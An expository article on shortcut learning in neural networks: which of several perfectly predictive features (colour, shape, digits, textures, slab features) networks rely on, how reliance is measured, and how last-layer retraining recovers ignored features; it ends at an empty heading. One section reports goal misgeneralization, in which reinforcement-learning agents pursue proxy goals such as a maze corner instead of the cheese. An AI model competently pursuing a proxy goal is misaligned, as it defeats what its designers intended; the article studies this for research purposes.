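# Which of several perfectly predictive features a neural network comes to rely on

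## When several features fit the training labels equally well

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. To build an image classifier, engineers collect example images and give each one a *training label*, the answer they want from the network. A training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the *training loss*. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the loss for a single example as the difference between the network's prediction and the label.

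A *feature*, which some papers call a "cue", is a property of the input that a network could use to decide its output, such as the colour of an object, its shape, or the grass behind a cow. Training data often contain several features that agree on every example. If every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass and no other animal does, the animal's shape and the grass both predict the label "cow" without error. A network that detects grass then gives the same answers on the training images as one that detects cows. The loss depends only on those answers, so it is the same for both networks. The feature a network ends up using must therefore depend on its architecture, its random starting weights, or the way training changes them. Researchers call the built-in tendencies of a network and its training procedure its *inductive bias*.

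### Nine combinations, three of them labelled

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built a controlled version of the problem for deep neural networks (DNNs), modelled on a card-sorting test from neuroscience. In a small example of their design, objects come in three colours and three shapes, making nine combinations. The network trains on only three of these combinations, each with its own label.

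| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | free | free |
| Green | free | 2 | free |
| Blue | free | free | 3 |

A labelling rule assigns one of the three labels to each cell. The training data fix three cells and leave six free, so 3^6 = 729 different rules fit the data perfectly. "Use colour" is one of them (red is 1, green is 2, blue is 3), and "use shape" is another. Only 2^6 = 64 of the 729 give every free cell a label that either its colour or its shape indicates. The other 665 give at least one free cell a label that neither indicates, such as calling a red square a 3. Adding size as a third feature, with three values, gives 27 cells, 24 of them free, and about 282 billion rules that fit.

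Scimeca and colleagues put the same point in terms of weights. Write Θ_diag for the set of weight settings with zero loss on the three training cells, Θ_colour for those with zero loss on all nine cells when colour sets the labels, and Θ_shape likewise. Then

Θ_colour ⊂ Θ_diag, Θ_shape ⊂ Θ_diag, and Θ_colour ∩ Θ_shape = ∅.

The first two hold because the loss is an average of non-negative terms, one per cell, and is zero only if every term is zero, so a network that is right on all nine cells is also right on the three. The third holds because no network can output both 1 and 2 for a red square. Training searches for a point in Θ_diag, which contains both solutions.

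The usual safeguard of testing on images held back from training doesn't help here, because a random share of the same data contains only the same three combinations. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with pictures of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location or the number of white pixels (moons were smaller) was enough on its own to classify the images in both the training set and the ordinary test set. A small fully connected network did well on the ordinary test but fell to random guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places, because it had learned location.

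### Conflict examples

A *conflict example* is a test input on which features that agreed throughout training indicate different labels. All six free cells in the grid are conflict examples. If a trained network gives a red square the label 1, its answer follows colour. Label 2 follows shape, and label 3 follows neither.

A single answer could be due to chance, so Scimeca and colleagues scored networks on every cell, once with colour as the correct label and once with shape. A rule that uses only colour gets all nine cells right under the colour labels but only three under the shape labels, because the two sets of labels agree only on the cells used in training.

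| Rule that fits the training data | Accuracy, labels by colour | Accuracy, labels by shape |
|---|---|---|
| Always colour | 100% | 33.3% |
| Always shape | 33.3% | 100% |
| Colour on three free cells, shape on the other three | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Neither, on all six free cells | 33.3% | 33.3% |

For any rule that fits the training data, the two scores can add up to at most 133.3%. A network with a perfect colour score must score 33.3% on shape, however well it could have learned shape from other data. The low number is therefore no sign that shape was too hard. (In the actual experiments colour won easily.)

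### Terms for comparing features

*Predictivity* is how often a feature indicates the correct training label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) expresses it as a probability, so a feature that indicates the correct label on 90 of 100 training examples has a predictivity of 0.9. In the nine-cell grid, colour and shape both have a predictivity of 1.0.

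*Availability* is how easily a network can extract a feature from the raw input. Hermann and colleagues varied it without changing how well the feature predicts the label. They raised it by amplifying the feature's signal, or in images by enlarging the object that carried the feature, and lowered it by passing the feature through layers of nonlinear transformation.

A network's *reliance* on a feature is how much its outputs change when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. Nine pairs of cells in the grid have the same shape but different colours. The output of a pure colour rule differs within all nine of these pairs, and within none of the nine pairs that have the same colour but different shapes.

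The last two terms depend on what the designers wanted. The *core feature* defines the task they had in mind. A *shortcut feature* works on the training data but fails where the network is meant to work. The three training cells don't show whether colour or shape is the shortcut, because that depends on which of the two the designers wanted the network to sort by.

Usage varies. Hermann and colleagues reserve "shortcut" for a feature that is more available and less predictive than the core one, which leaves out exact ties. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, remark that the field has no unified definition and offer one for tasks with two classes. For them a core feature takes the same value on two inputs exactly when the inputs have the same true label, across all possible inputs and not just those in training. Their definition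 of a shortcut compares two features in a given model. For each feature k, take all pairs of inputs that differ in k and agree in the other feature, and compute

S_k = (share of pairs given the same output) − (share of pairs with the same true label).

The shortcut bias towards colour over shape is (S_shape − S_colour) / 2. With two colours, two shapes and shape as the true label, a network that classifies purely by colour has S_colour = 0 − 1 = −1 and S_shape = 1 − 0 = 1, so its bias is 1, the maximum. A network that classifies by shape scores 0 on both, so its bias is 0. On this account, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the particular model's errors, so the same dataset can contain a shortcut for one network but not for another.

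Animals can also learn a different feature from the one an experimenter had in mind. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was surprising because rats have at best crude colour vision. The rats were in fact telling the paints apart by odour, which corresponded to colour on every wall. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the rats no longer appeared to distinguish the colours. The story is an unpublished anecdote that Nicholas Rawlins told one of the paper's authors in the early 1990s and confirmed by email in 2019.

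### Measuring reliance in photographs

The maze experimenters removed a feature rather than putting two features in conflict. Studies of photographs use both methods, which can give different results.

The best-known conflict images date from 2019 and combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Convolutional networks (a standard design for images) trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, tended to classify them by texture, while people tended to use shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the two cues are often unbalanced. For example, a keyboard shape filled with elephant texture is no longer recognisable as a keyboard. They also object to the usual score, the share of shape answers among all answers that match either shape or texture. A network that gets the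 shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time receives the same score as one with 80% and 20%, though the first rarely identifies either.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that when features conflict in a doctored image, a network may follow one because it is more conspicuous there, which may not show how much the network depends on that feature in ordinary images. They suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small patches of the image, which destroyed local shape. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape.

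But shuffling may do more damage than smoothing. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) blurred images to suppress texture and warped them with a grid to suppress shape, at strengths that made the image categories about equally hard to separate. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture after all. Their measure of damage uses hand-designed image statistics, so it isn't definitive. Still, it is hard to infer reliance from a drop in accuracy after suppression without an estimate of how much information the suppression removed. It seems safest to run both conflict and suppression tests, as *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) does with separate sets of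 matched, conflicting, texture-suppressed and object-suppressed images.

### What a network represents and what it relies on

A network that uses colour to choose its answers may still carry information about shape. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). A feature's *decodability* is how accurately the probe can predict it from these activations. High decodability is not evidence that the network relies on the feature.

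Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed that the information decodable from a vision transformer's activations can differ from the information the network relies on. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each patch, plus a summary list from which it computes the answer. Huang and Chang trained one to count black rectangles and used probes to measure how well each layer's activations revealed the count. To test for reliance, they copied activations from one image's run into another's, for example from an image with two objects into an image with one, and checked whether the answer changed from one to two.

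In the final layers, probes read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' activations had no effect. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but copying a single object's activations could flip the answer. These results come from one network on artificial images, with 20 image pairs for the copying tests. One counterexample is still enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use the information it contains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends testing for use by removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

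### Two goals that earn the same reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent's weights so that it collects more reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that earns reward by reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner during training, going to the cheese and going to the corner require the same moves and earn the same reward. Reaching the cheese is the *intended goal*, which the designers wanted the agent to pursue, while reaching the corner is a *proxy goal*, a different goal that earned the same reward during training.

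Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. Such a maze gives no training signal against the proxy. A maze with the cheese away from the corner can be distinguishing, and it serves the same purpose as a conflict example for a classifier. Even if 1% of training mazes are distinguishing, an agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 of average reward, provided total reward per maze lies between 0 and 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore produce that agent.

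*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations although its training reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order while an expert bot led the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated negative reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) had reported the first demonstrations, including an agent in the video game CoinRun that ran past the coin to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues use "pursue" to describe behaviour, so the agent must act as if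 it had the goal, but the network need not contain any representation of it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a small theorem about this problem. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. If a training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training, and pursuing the second goal somewhere outside training gives very poor results by the standard of the first, then the method may return an agent that misgeneralizes. As with the 729 rules, nothing in the feedback excludes such an agent. The theorem gives no probability, and it assumes a method that is indifferent among agents that do equally well. Real training is not indifferent between colour and shape. Langosco and colleagues expected it also to favour proxies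 that depend on simpler features than the intended goal or bring reward more often.

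## Experiments in which every feature predicts the label perfectly

Between 2019 and 2021, four groups trained networks on data in which several features each predicted every training label perfectly, then determined which feature the networks had learned. All four found that networks consistently learned some features over others. The studies differ in what they measured and in what they counted as an easy feature.

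### A pixel pattern against a code of symbols

In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) generated black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels in three classes. Each image contained two cues of 27 pixels each. One was a scatter of dots, which lay evenly across the image in the first class, towards the centre in the second and towards the corners in the third. The other was a group of three small symbols at random positions. The first class had one plus sign and two crosses, the second had two plus signs and one cross, and the third had three plus signs.

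They trained fully connected networks on 22,500 images and tested them on images with both cues or only one. These are the average accuracies over five runs for a network with one hidden layer of 100 units:

| Trained on | Tested on both cues | Tested on dots only | Tested on symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 97.5% | 96.2% | 33.3% |
| Dots only | 79.2% | 99.3% | 33.5% |
| Symbols only | 67.9% | 38.7% | 100% |

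Guessing among three classes gives 33.3%, so the network trained on both cues performed at chance when given only the symbols. The same architecture can learn the symbols perfectly, as the last row shows. Eleven other configurations, with up to ten hidden layers and up to 500 units per layer, scored between 32.8% and 33.4% on the symbols alone after training on both cues.

Removing a cue is an imprecise test, because an image without dots looks unlike anything in the training data. Adding a cue can cause a similar problem. The network in the second row classified the dot patterns almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell by 20 percentage points when symbols were added to the images. Conflict examples are more informative. Wolnitza and Dellen made a test set in which 23% of the images had the dot pattern of a wrong class. If the network trained on both cues used only the dots, with its usual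 accuracy of 97.5%, it would classify about 75% of this set correctly. It scored 75.6%, so it relied on the dots even where the symbols contradicted them.

Wolnitza and Dellen attribute the preference to learning time. In their explanation, the loss has two equally deep minima, and training ends in the one it can reach in fewer steps. Networks needed an average of 95 epochs (passes through the training set) to learn the dots alone and 849 to learn the symbols alone. Networks with both cues converged in 46 epochs, but they also stopped at a lower accuracy than the networks that saw only dots. Their faster convergence is therefore not clear evidence that the symbols helped, and the conflict images show no sign that these networks used the symbols.

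The ninefold gap in learning time is probably due largely to the architecture. A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, so it has to learn to recognise a plus sign separately at each position, whereas it can tell the dot patterns apart by adding up the pixel values in the centre and the corners. The study tested only one pair of cues on one type of network, so it doesn't show whether learning time generally predicts which cue a network will rely on.

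### Colour, shape and texture in pairs

Hermann and Lampinen, in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), used richer images and convolutional networks. Each image in their Trifeature dataset shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, at a random position and angle, with 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations. For the experiments with two perfectly predictive features, they drew training sets of 4,900 images in which each shape always appeared with the same colour or, in other sets, the same texture. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. The third feature varied independently of the label.

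Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and ResNet-50 on these datasets, froze the weights, and fitted linear probes to the activations in the upper layers. They trained the probes on images in which the features varied independently, so a shape probe could not succeed by using colour. They also fitted probes to untrained networks with random weights.

Probes could decode the features even from untrained networks. In the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, they decoded colour perfectly, shape less accurately and texture least accurately. Accuracy for shape and texture was still clearly above chance, which was 14.3% because each feature had seven possible values.

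Training on data in which two features each predicted the label perfectly kept this order. When the features were shape and colour, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so. When they were shape and texture, shape was more decodable. The order was the same in AlexNet and ResNet-50. In some layers of AlexNet, training made the less decodable feature harder to decode than it had been before, even though it predicted every label. This happened to shape in two layers when it was paired with colour, and to texture in the last convolutional layer when it was paired with shape.

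These results concern what the networks represent, not what they rely on. The experiment on tied pairs has no conflict examples, such as a triangle in the colour that always went with trapezoids, so it doesn't show which feature determines the network's answer. A network with near-perfect information about colour and degraded information about shape probably answers by colour, though it could also use the remaining information about shape.

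The match with untrained networks is useful because anyone can check it before training a model, and Hermann and Lampinen recommend it as a cheap way to predict which features a model might use. But this experiment is weak evidence for it, because there are only two pairs and random guessing would get both right one time in four. The agreement between the two architectures also adds less than agreement between very different networks would, since both are convolutional.

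### One simple feature against many complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues directly tested which features networks rely on, using data for which they could define simplicity exactly. Each feature is a single number, and the two labels occupy separate stretches of the number line. A *linear* feature has one label on each side of zero, while a *k-slab* feature has labels that alternate over k stretches.

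| Feature | Labels from left to right | Cuts needed to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A B | 1 |
| 3-slab | A B A | 2 |
| 5-slab | A B A B A | 4 |
| 7-slab | A B A B A B A | 6 |

A feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces to classify as well as the feature allows. A k-slab feature needs k − 1 pieces. In the main dataset, one linear feature and 49 independent 5-slab features each predict the label perfectly. The researchers rotated the data at random, so no single input number corresponds to one feature.

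To measure reliance they used the *randomized AUC*, which works as follows:

1. Choose a set of features S, for example the linear one alone.
2. In every test input, replace the values of S with those from another input picked at random, and leave the other features and the label as they are. The values in S are still typical but no longer carry any information about the label.
3. Rank the test inputs by the network's output and compute the area under the precision-recall curve, a standard score for rankings.

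When the two labels are equally common, a score of 1.0 means that every positive example ranks above every negative one, and 0.5 means that the ranking is unrelated to the labels. If randomizing S lowers the score to 0.5, the network depends on S. If randomizing everything except S leaves the score at 1.0, the network can rank the inputs perfectly using S alone.

Networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units gave these results:

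| Simplest feature | Other features | AUC, simplest randomized | AUC, all others randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear | 49 five-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One linear | 249 five-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab | 49 seven-slab | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab | 249 seven-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Networks relied on the simplest feature even when other features outnumbered it 249 to one. They ignore the 5-slab features in the upper half of the table but rely on one in the lower half. So networks can learn 5-slab features, but they ignore them when a simpler feature is available. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the remaining features.

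A network could give the complex features a little weight and still have an AUC of 1.00, because AUC depends only on the order of the outputs. The researchers therefore compared the raw output scores before and after randomizing all the complex features, and the two distributions were essentially the same. They also searched for a single small perturbation that would change the network's answers when added to any input. On the data with a linear feature, 99.6% of this perturbation was on that feature.

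A network that used all 50 features would be harder to fool, because an attacker would have to alter many of them at once. Training didn't find such a solution, although the networks were large enough to represent it. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, for three optimizers (the procedures that update the weights), and for four activation functions (the function each unit applies to its input). Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. Networks that started from weights already trained to use 7-slab features could still rely on those features to some extent, but they also came to rely on the linear feature.

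Starting weights matter more when no feature is simpler than the others. In a dataset made entirely of 5-slab features, networks with different random starting weights came to rely on different features. Averaging the outputs of five such networks, each trained on too little data, raised accuracy from about 75% to roughly 90%. When the data also contained a linear feature, even a noisy one, the networks all relied on it and made the same mistakes, so averaging did not improve accuracy.

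Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to make it fail, didn't help either. On data with ten 5-slab and ten 7-slab features, networks trained against weak attacks resisted them by combining several 5-slab features and still ignored all the 7-slab ones. When the attacks were strong enough that resisting them required both kinds of feature, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

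### Digits above photographs

The same paper introduced MNIST-CIFAR, an image version of the problem that later researchers have reused many times. Each image has a handwritten digit from MNIST on top and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 underneath. Every image in one class combines a 0 with a car, and every image in the other combines a 1 with a truck.

Four standard convolutional networks trained on 50,000 of these images all relied on the digit alone. Their AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52 with the digits randomized and 1.00 with the photographs randomized. Other pairs of digits and photographs gave the same result. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so it was able to tell cars from trucks.

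That figure also means that the two features are not equally predictive in practice. The kind of vehicle determines the label in every image, but GoogLeNet made errors identifying it, while the digits are easy to read almost perfectly. A network might prefer the digit because it allows lower loss, as well as because it is simpler. The slab experiments don't have this weakness, because networks could reach 100% accuracy from the complex features alone.

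Recent replications have produced the same basic result. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the experiment with a small vision transformer. The transformer's accuracy was 99.85% on ordinary test images, 99.85% with the photographs randomized and 48.05% with the digits randomized. Adding a training penalty that favours simpler functions changed none of these figures by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

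*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used a version with ten classes and fully connected networks. With ReLU, the most common activation function, the networks relied only on the digits, and their accuracy on the photographs was no better than the 10% expected by chance. The researchers then fitted a new activation function to do well on validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. Networks with this function, trained on the same ambiguous data, relied more on the photographs.

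This suggests that the preference comes partly from the design of the network, and that the training algorithm doesn't force it. But accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on data where only the photographs predicted the label, and with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits. To find the new function, the researchers also needed images in which the digit and the photograph didn't both predict the label, and the training data contain no such images.

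*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that networks learn more about the photographs when trained with Adam than with plain stochastic gradient descent, but its digits agree with the label only 95% of the time, so the features aren't equally predictive. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds attention to the photographs in trained networks after keeping only the networks' top-ranked spectral components.

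### A ranking that holds across architectures

Scimeca and colleagues used the grid design described earlier to compare more than two perfectly predictive features at once, testing on conflict examples. Their main data came from DSprites, a set of computer-generated images of simple shapes on a black background, to which they added colour. Colour, shape, size and orientation each took three values, one for each label, while position varied at random.

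A fully connected network, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer were each trained ten times with different starting weights. All three strongly preferred colour, scoring near 100% when colour set the correct labels. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% on the other features, as a network must when it follows colour alone. ResNet20 also relied somewhat on size, shape and orientation, in that order. The transformer was trained with stochastic gradient descent and the others with Adam, so the preference for colour doesn't depend on the optimizer.

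When the researchers left colour out of the competing features, size took its place and the rest of the order stayed the same. Similarly, with Shah and colleagues' data, networks relied on a linear feature rather than a 5-slab one, but on a 5-slab feature rather than a 7-slab one.

The second dataset, UTKFace, contains about 33,000 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Each attribute had two values in this experiment. All three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though no attribute dominated as colour had. Scimeca and colleagues see a parallel with colour and conclude that networks tend to rely on skin colour. This is only a reasonable guess, because the experiment doesn't separate skin colour from everything else that varies with the ethnicity labels.

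None of the three attributes (age, gender and ethnicity) accounted by itself for the networks' perfect accuracy on the training combinations, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used some unlabelled cue. That is plausible for photographs, but the scores can be explained without one. A network that took a majority vote of the three attributes would get every training combination right and score 75% on each attribute. An answer that matched none of the attributes would be evidence of a hidden cue, but no such answer is possible, because there are only two labels and every conflict image has at least one attribute pointing to each.

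### What "easy" means in each study

All four studies conclude that networks rely more on the easier feature. This would be circular if "easier" just meant "the one that networks rely on more", so each study needs a measure of ease that doesn't depend on which feature the network ends up using.

| Study | An easy feature is one that ... | What the measure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Wolnitza and Dellen | a network learns in few epochs when it is the only cue | Architecture and training settings |
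| Hermann and Lampinen | a linear probe can read from an untrained network | Architecture and random weights |
| Shah and colleagues | needs few linear pieces to separate the labels | The data only |
| Scimeca and colleagues | a very small network can memorise | The family of networks tried |

These measures can disagree. Shrinking a linear feature to a hundredth of its range doesn't change its simplicity by the slab measure, because the feature still needs only one cut. But a network would probably take longer to learn it, and it would be harder to read with a probe on an untrained network when noise is present. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues would call the shrunken feature less available. None of the four studies scored the same features on all four measures, so they can't show which measure predicts best when the measures disagree.

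The slab measure is the most exact, but it applies only to features that are single numbers, so it can't be used to count the cuts needed to tell a car from a truck. For MNIST-CIFAR, Shah and colleagues treat the digits as the counterpart of the linear feature and the photographs as that of the slabs. This is an analogy rather than a measurement, though most people would agree that the digits are simpler.

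Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a definition that could in principle cover all these cases. They model a trained network as the rule p that has the lowest total cost

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's errors cost. If two features both predict every label perfectly, D is zero for both rules and only L matters. It follows that collecting more data of the same kind will never change the winner of an exact tie. More data can change the outcome only if the features differ in how well they predict.

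### What synthetic data leave open

In these experiments the researchers chose the features, made them easy to separate, and often made one far easier than the other. We can't tell from a preference for one cut over four, or for a digit over a photograph, what happens when two features are almost equally easy. Preferences were milder on the face photographs, and different networks relied on different slabs when the slabs were equally simple. These findings suggest that when features are close in difficulty, results may be mixed or depend on the random start.

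The same test is hard to run on realistic images, where features overlap and nobody can list them all. Kim and colleagues tried to bring some of its control to photographs. They built pairs of shape and texture cues that both people and networks can recognise, and scored networks by where the correct category ranks among all possible answers, because looking only at a few preselected categories can distort the result. This compares the two chosen cues more fairly, but it can't rule out a third cue that nobody thought to include.

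The four studies also kept the mix of training data constant throughout training. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* varied it over time, in synthetic tasks and in CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with artificial textures. Networks trained early on with a highly predictive texture did well on images where the texture matched the label and often failed where it conflicted. They handled conflicts better if the texture was just as visible but less predictive early on. Degrading the images while leaving the texture predictive was often not enough to prevent the shortcut. In the photographs, later training on data rich in the shortcut quickly removed the benefit of starting with a less predictive texture.

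## What becomes of the feature the network does not rely on

A network trained on MNIST-CIFAR classifies images by the digit rather than the photograph. It may never have learned to tell cars from trucks, and then someone has to retrain it on images where the digit and the photograph disagree. It may have learned the difference without using it, in which case it might be enough to adjust the last layer, which turns the network's activations into an answer. Or it may use the photograph only when the digit leaves the answer unclear. That network can already tell cars from trucks, but it will still misclassify images whose digit is misleading.

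### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks often learn the core feature even when they rely on a shortcut. They freeze every layer except the last, then fit a new last layer on a small set of images in which the two features vary independently. If the new layer can classify images by the core feature, the frozen layers must contain information about that feature.

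One of the datasets Kirichenko and colleagues used, Waterbirds, combines cut-out birds with backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to name the type of bird. In one version, waterbirds always appear on water and landbirds always appear on land. They scored networks by *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a network handles worst. A ResNet-50 scored only 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on birds without backgrounds.

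The networks used the bird even when there was also a background to go by. When bird and background agree on every training image, classifying birds and classifying backgrounds are the same task, so the researchers tested the networks with each feature as the correct answer. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% for the bird and 36.1% for the background. A network that used only the background would have scored near 0% on the first test and much higher on the second. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of birds, so they may have learned what they knew about birds before they saw any of these images.

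Networks that start from random weights give a clearer test. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on MNIST-CIFAR and on two variants that replaced the cars and trucks with 7s and 9s or with coats and dresses. When both features predicted the label perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. Retraining the last layer raised it to 99% for 7s and 9s, but only to about 62% for cars and trucks.

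They also trained control networks on the top digits alone, then retrained the last layer on complete images. Although the lower half was absent from their original training, these networks reached 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. For the clothes and vehicles, this was about as good as the networks trained on both halves throughout. So there is no sign that training on a perfect tie taught the networks anything about cars and trucks, though it did teach them something about 7s and 9s.

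The results were much better when the top digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images. Retraining the last layer then recovered nearly all of the achievable accuracy, and beat the control on every dataset. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, offer an explanation. Write λ for the shortcut's predictivity, where 0.5 is chance. Once a network is making the best use of the shortcut, the training signal for the core feature is

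4λ(1 − λ)

times as strong as it would be if the shortcut were uninformative. This factor is 0.36 when λ is 0.9, about 0.04 when λ is 0.99, and zero when λ is 1. A few conflict examples are enough to keep the network learning the core feature slowly. With none, the signal dies away as the network fits the labels using the shortcut.

The formula assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features. Qiu and colleagues saw this separation in small networks trained on strings of bits, but did not prove that it must occur. The units that detected a strong shortcut remained after the network had learned the core feature, and retraining the last layer worked by reducing the weight on those units.

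Last-layer retraining also depends on the data used for it. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that the method works mainly because the retraining set has a better balance of feature combinations than the original training set. When the two sets had the same balance, retraining did no better than ordinary training. If the features always agree in the original data, images held out from it contain no examples where they conflict, so they provide no training signal that favors the core feature. Even balanced data may not be enough. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that networks retrained on balanced medical data could improve on the worst group and still be susceptible to shortcuts.

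### When the simpler feature leaves the answer open

In *Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees*, Du (2023) trained networks to identify the subject of a photograph paired with a digit. Automobiles and cats always came with a 1, and dogs and trucks with a 2, so the digit narrowed down the answer without determining it.

At test time, Du combined every subject with both digits. A ResNet-18 classified 99.73% of the images with a 1 as automobiles or cats, whatever the photograph showed. The photograph determined which of those two classes the network predicted. For example, it classified 99% of the dogs with a 1 as cats, and most of the trucks with a 1 as automobiles. Du named this pattern *hierarchical simplicity bias* because the network behaves like a decision tree that splits on the simplest feature first. When Du added an even simpler feature, a white patch in one corner, the network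 split on the patch first, then the digit, then the photograph.

The order didn't depend on which feature was more informative. When Du reversed the roles, so that the digit determined the label and the photograph only narrowed it down, the networks relied mostly on the digit and were highly accurate.

These networks had to learn from the photographs because the digit alone could not bring the training loss to zero. In the original MNIST-CIFAR data, the digit alone predicts the label perfectly, and Du notes that the two results are compatible.

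However, within both the vehicles and the animals in Du's data, the number and the photograph each predict the class perfectly. Among the vehicles, a 1 always means an automobile and a 2 a truck. Among the animals, a 1 always means a cat and a 2 a dog. The network therefore needs the photograph only to tell vehicles from animals. Du reported accuracy on the four classes and on this broader distinction. Dividing the first accuracy by the second shows how often the network named the right vehicle or animal when it had the broad category right.

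| Network | Four classes | Vehicle or animal | Right one within the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with digits | 49.24% | 96.83% | 50.9% |
| Same, last layer retrained | 68.12% | 97.55% | 69.8% |
| Trained on photographs only | 87.75% | 98.30% | 89.3% |

Chance in the last column is 50%. Retraining recovered about half of the gap between chance and the accuracy of the network trained on photographs only. So the frozen layers held some information about the distinction that the digit had made unnecessary, though some of that information may be a by-product of learning to tell vehicles from animals.

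### Blocking the digit

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by David Yunis posted in August 2026, reproduces Shah and colleagues' finding that randomizing the photographs made no difference. Yunis got networks to use the photographs only after he changed the training procedure. He did this with the original MNIST-CIFAR data, where the digits and the photographs both predict the label perfectly.

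The method works in rounds:

1. Train a four-layer, fully connected network in the ordinary way.
2. Break each weight matrix into its singular directions, which are ranked by how strongly the matrix responds to inputs along them, and record the top three.
3. Start again from new random weights, and during training remove any component of the weights or their updates that lies along a recorded direction.
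4. Add the new network's top three directions to the list and repeat.

After the first round, the top two directions in the first layer were digit detectors. In early rounds, swapping the digits in test images while keeping the labels produced nearly 100% error, while swapping the photographs at first changed nothing. In later rounds, once the procedure had blocked more of the ways to read the digit, swapping the photographs produced errors above 70%.

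Shah and colleagues measured what ordinary training produces, while Yunis showed that the same kind of network can learn to use the photographs from the same data if something stops it from using the digits, even without examples in which the two conflict. However, the later networks made more errors on ordinary validation images. In larger networks trained on ImageNet, the method did little better than training several networks from different random starts (30.4% against 29.8% on a transfer test).

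### Features that a network uses but represents weakly

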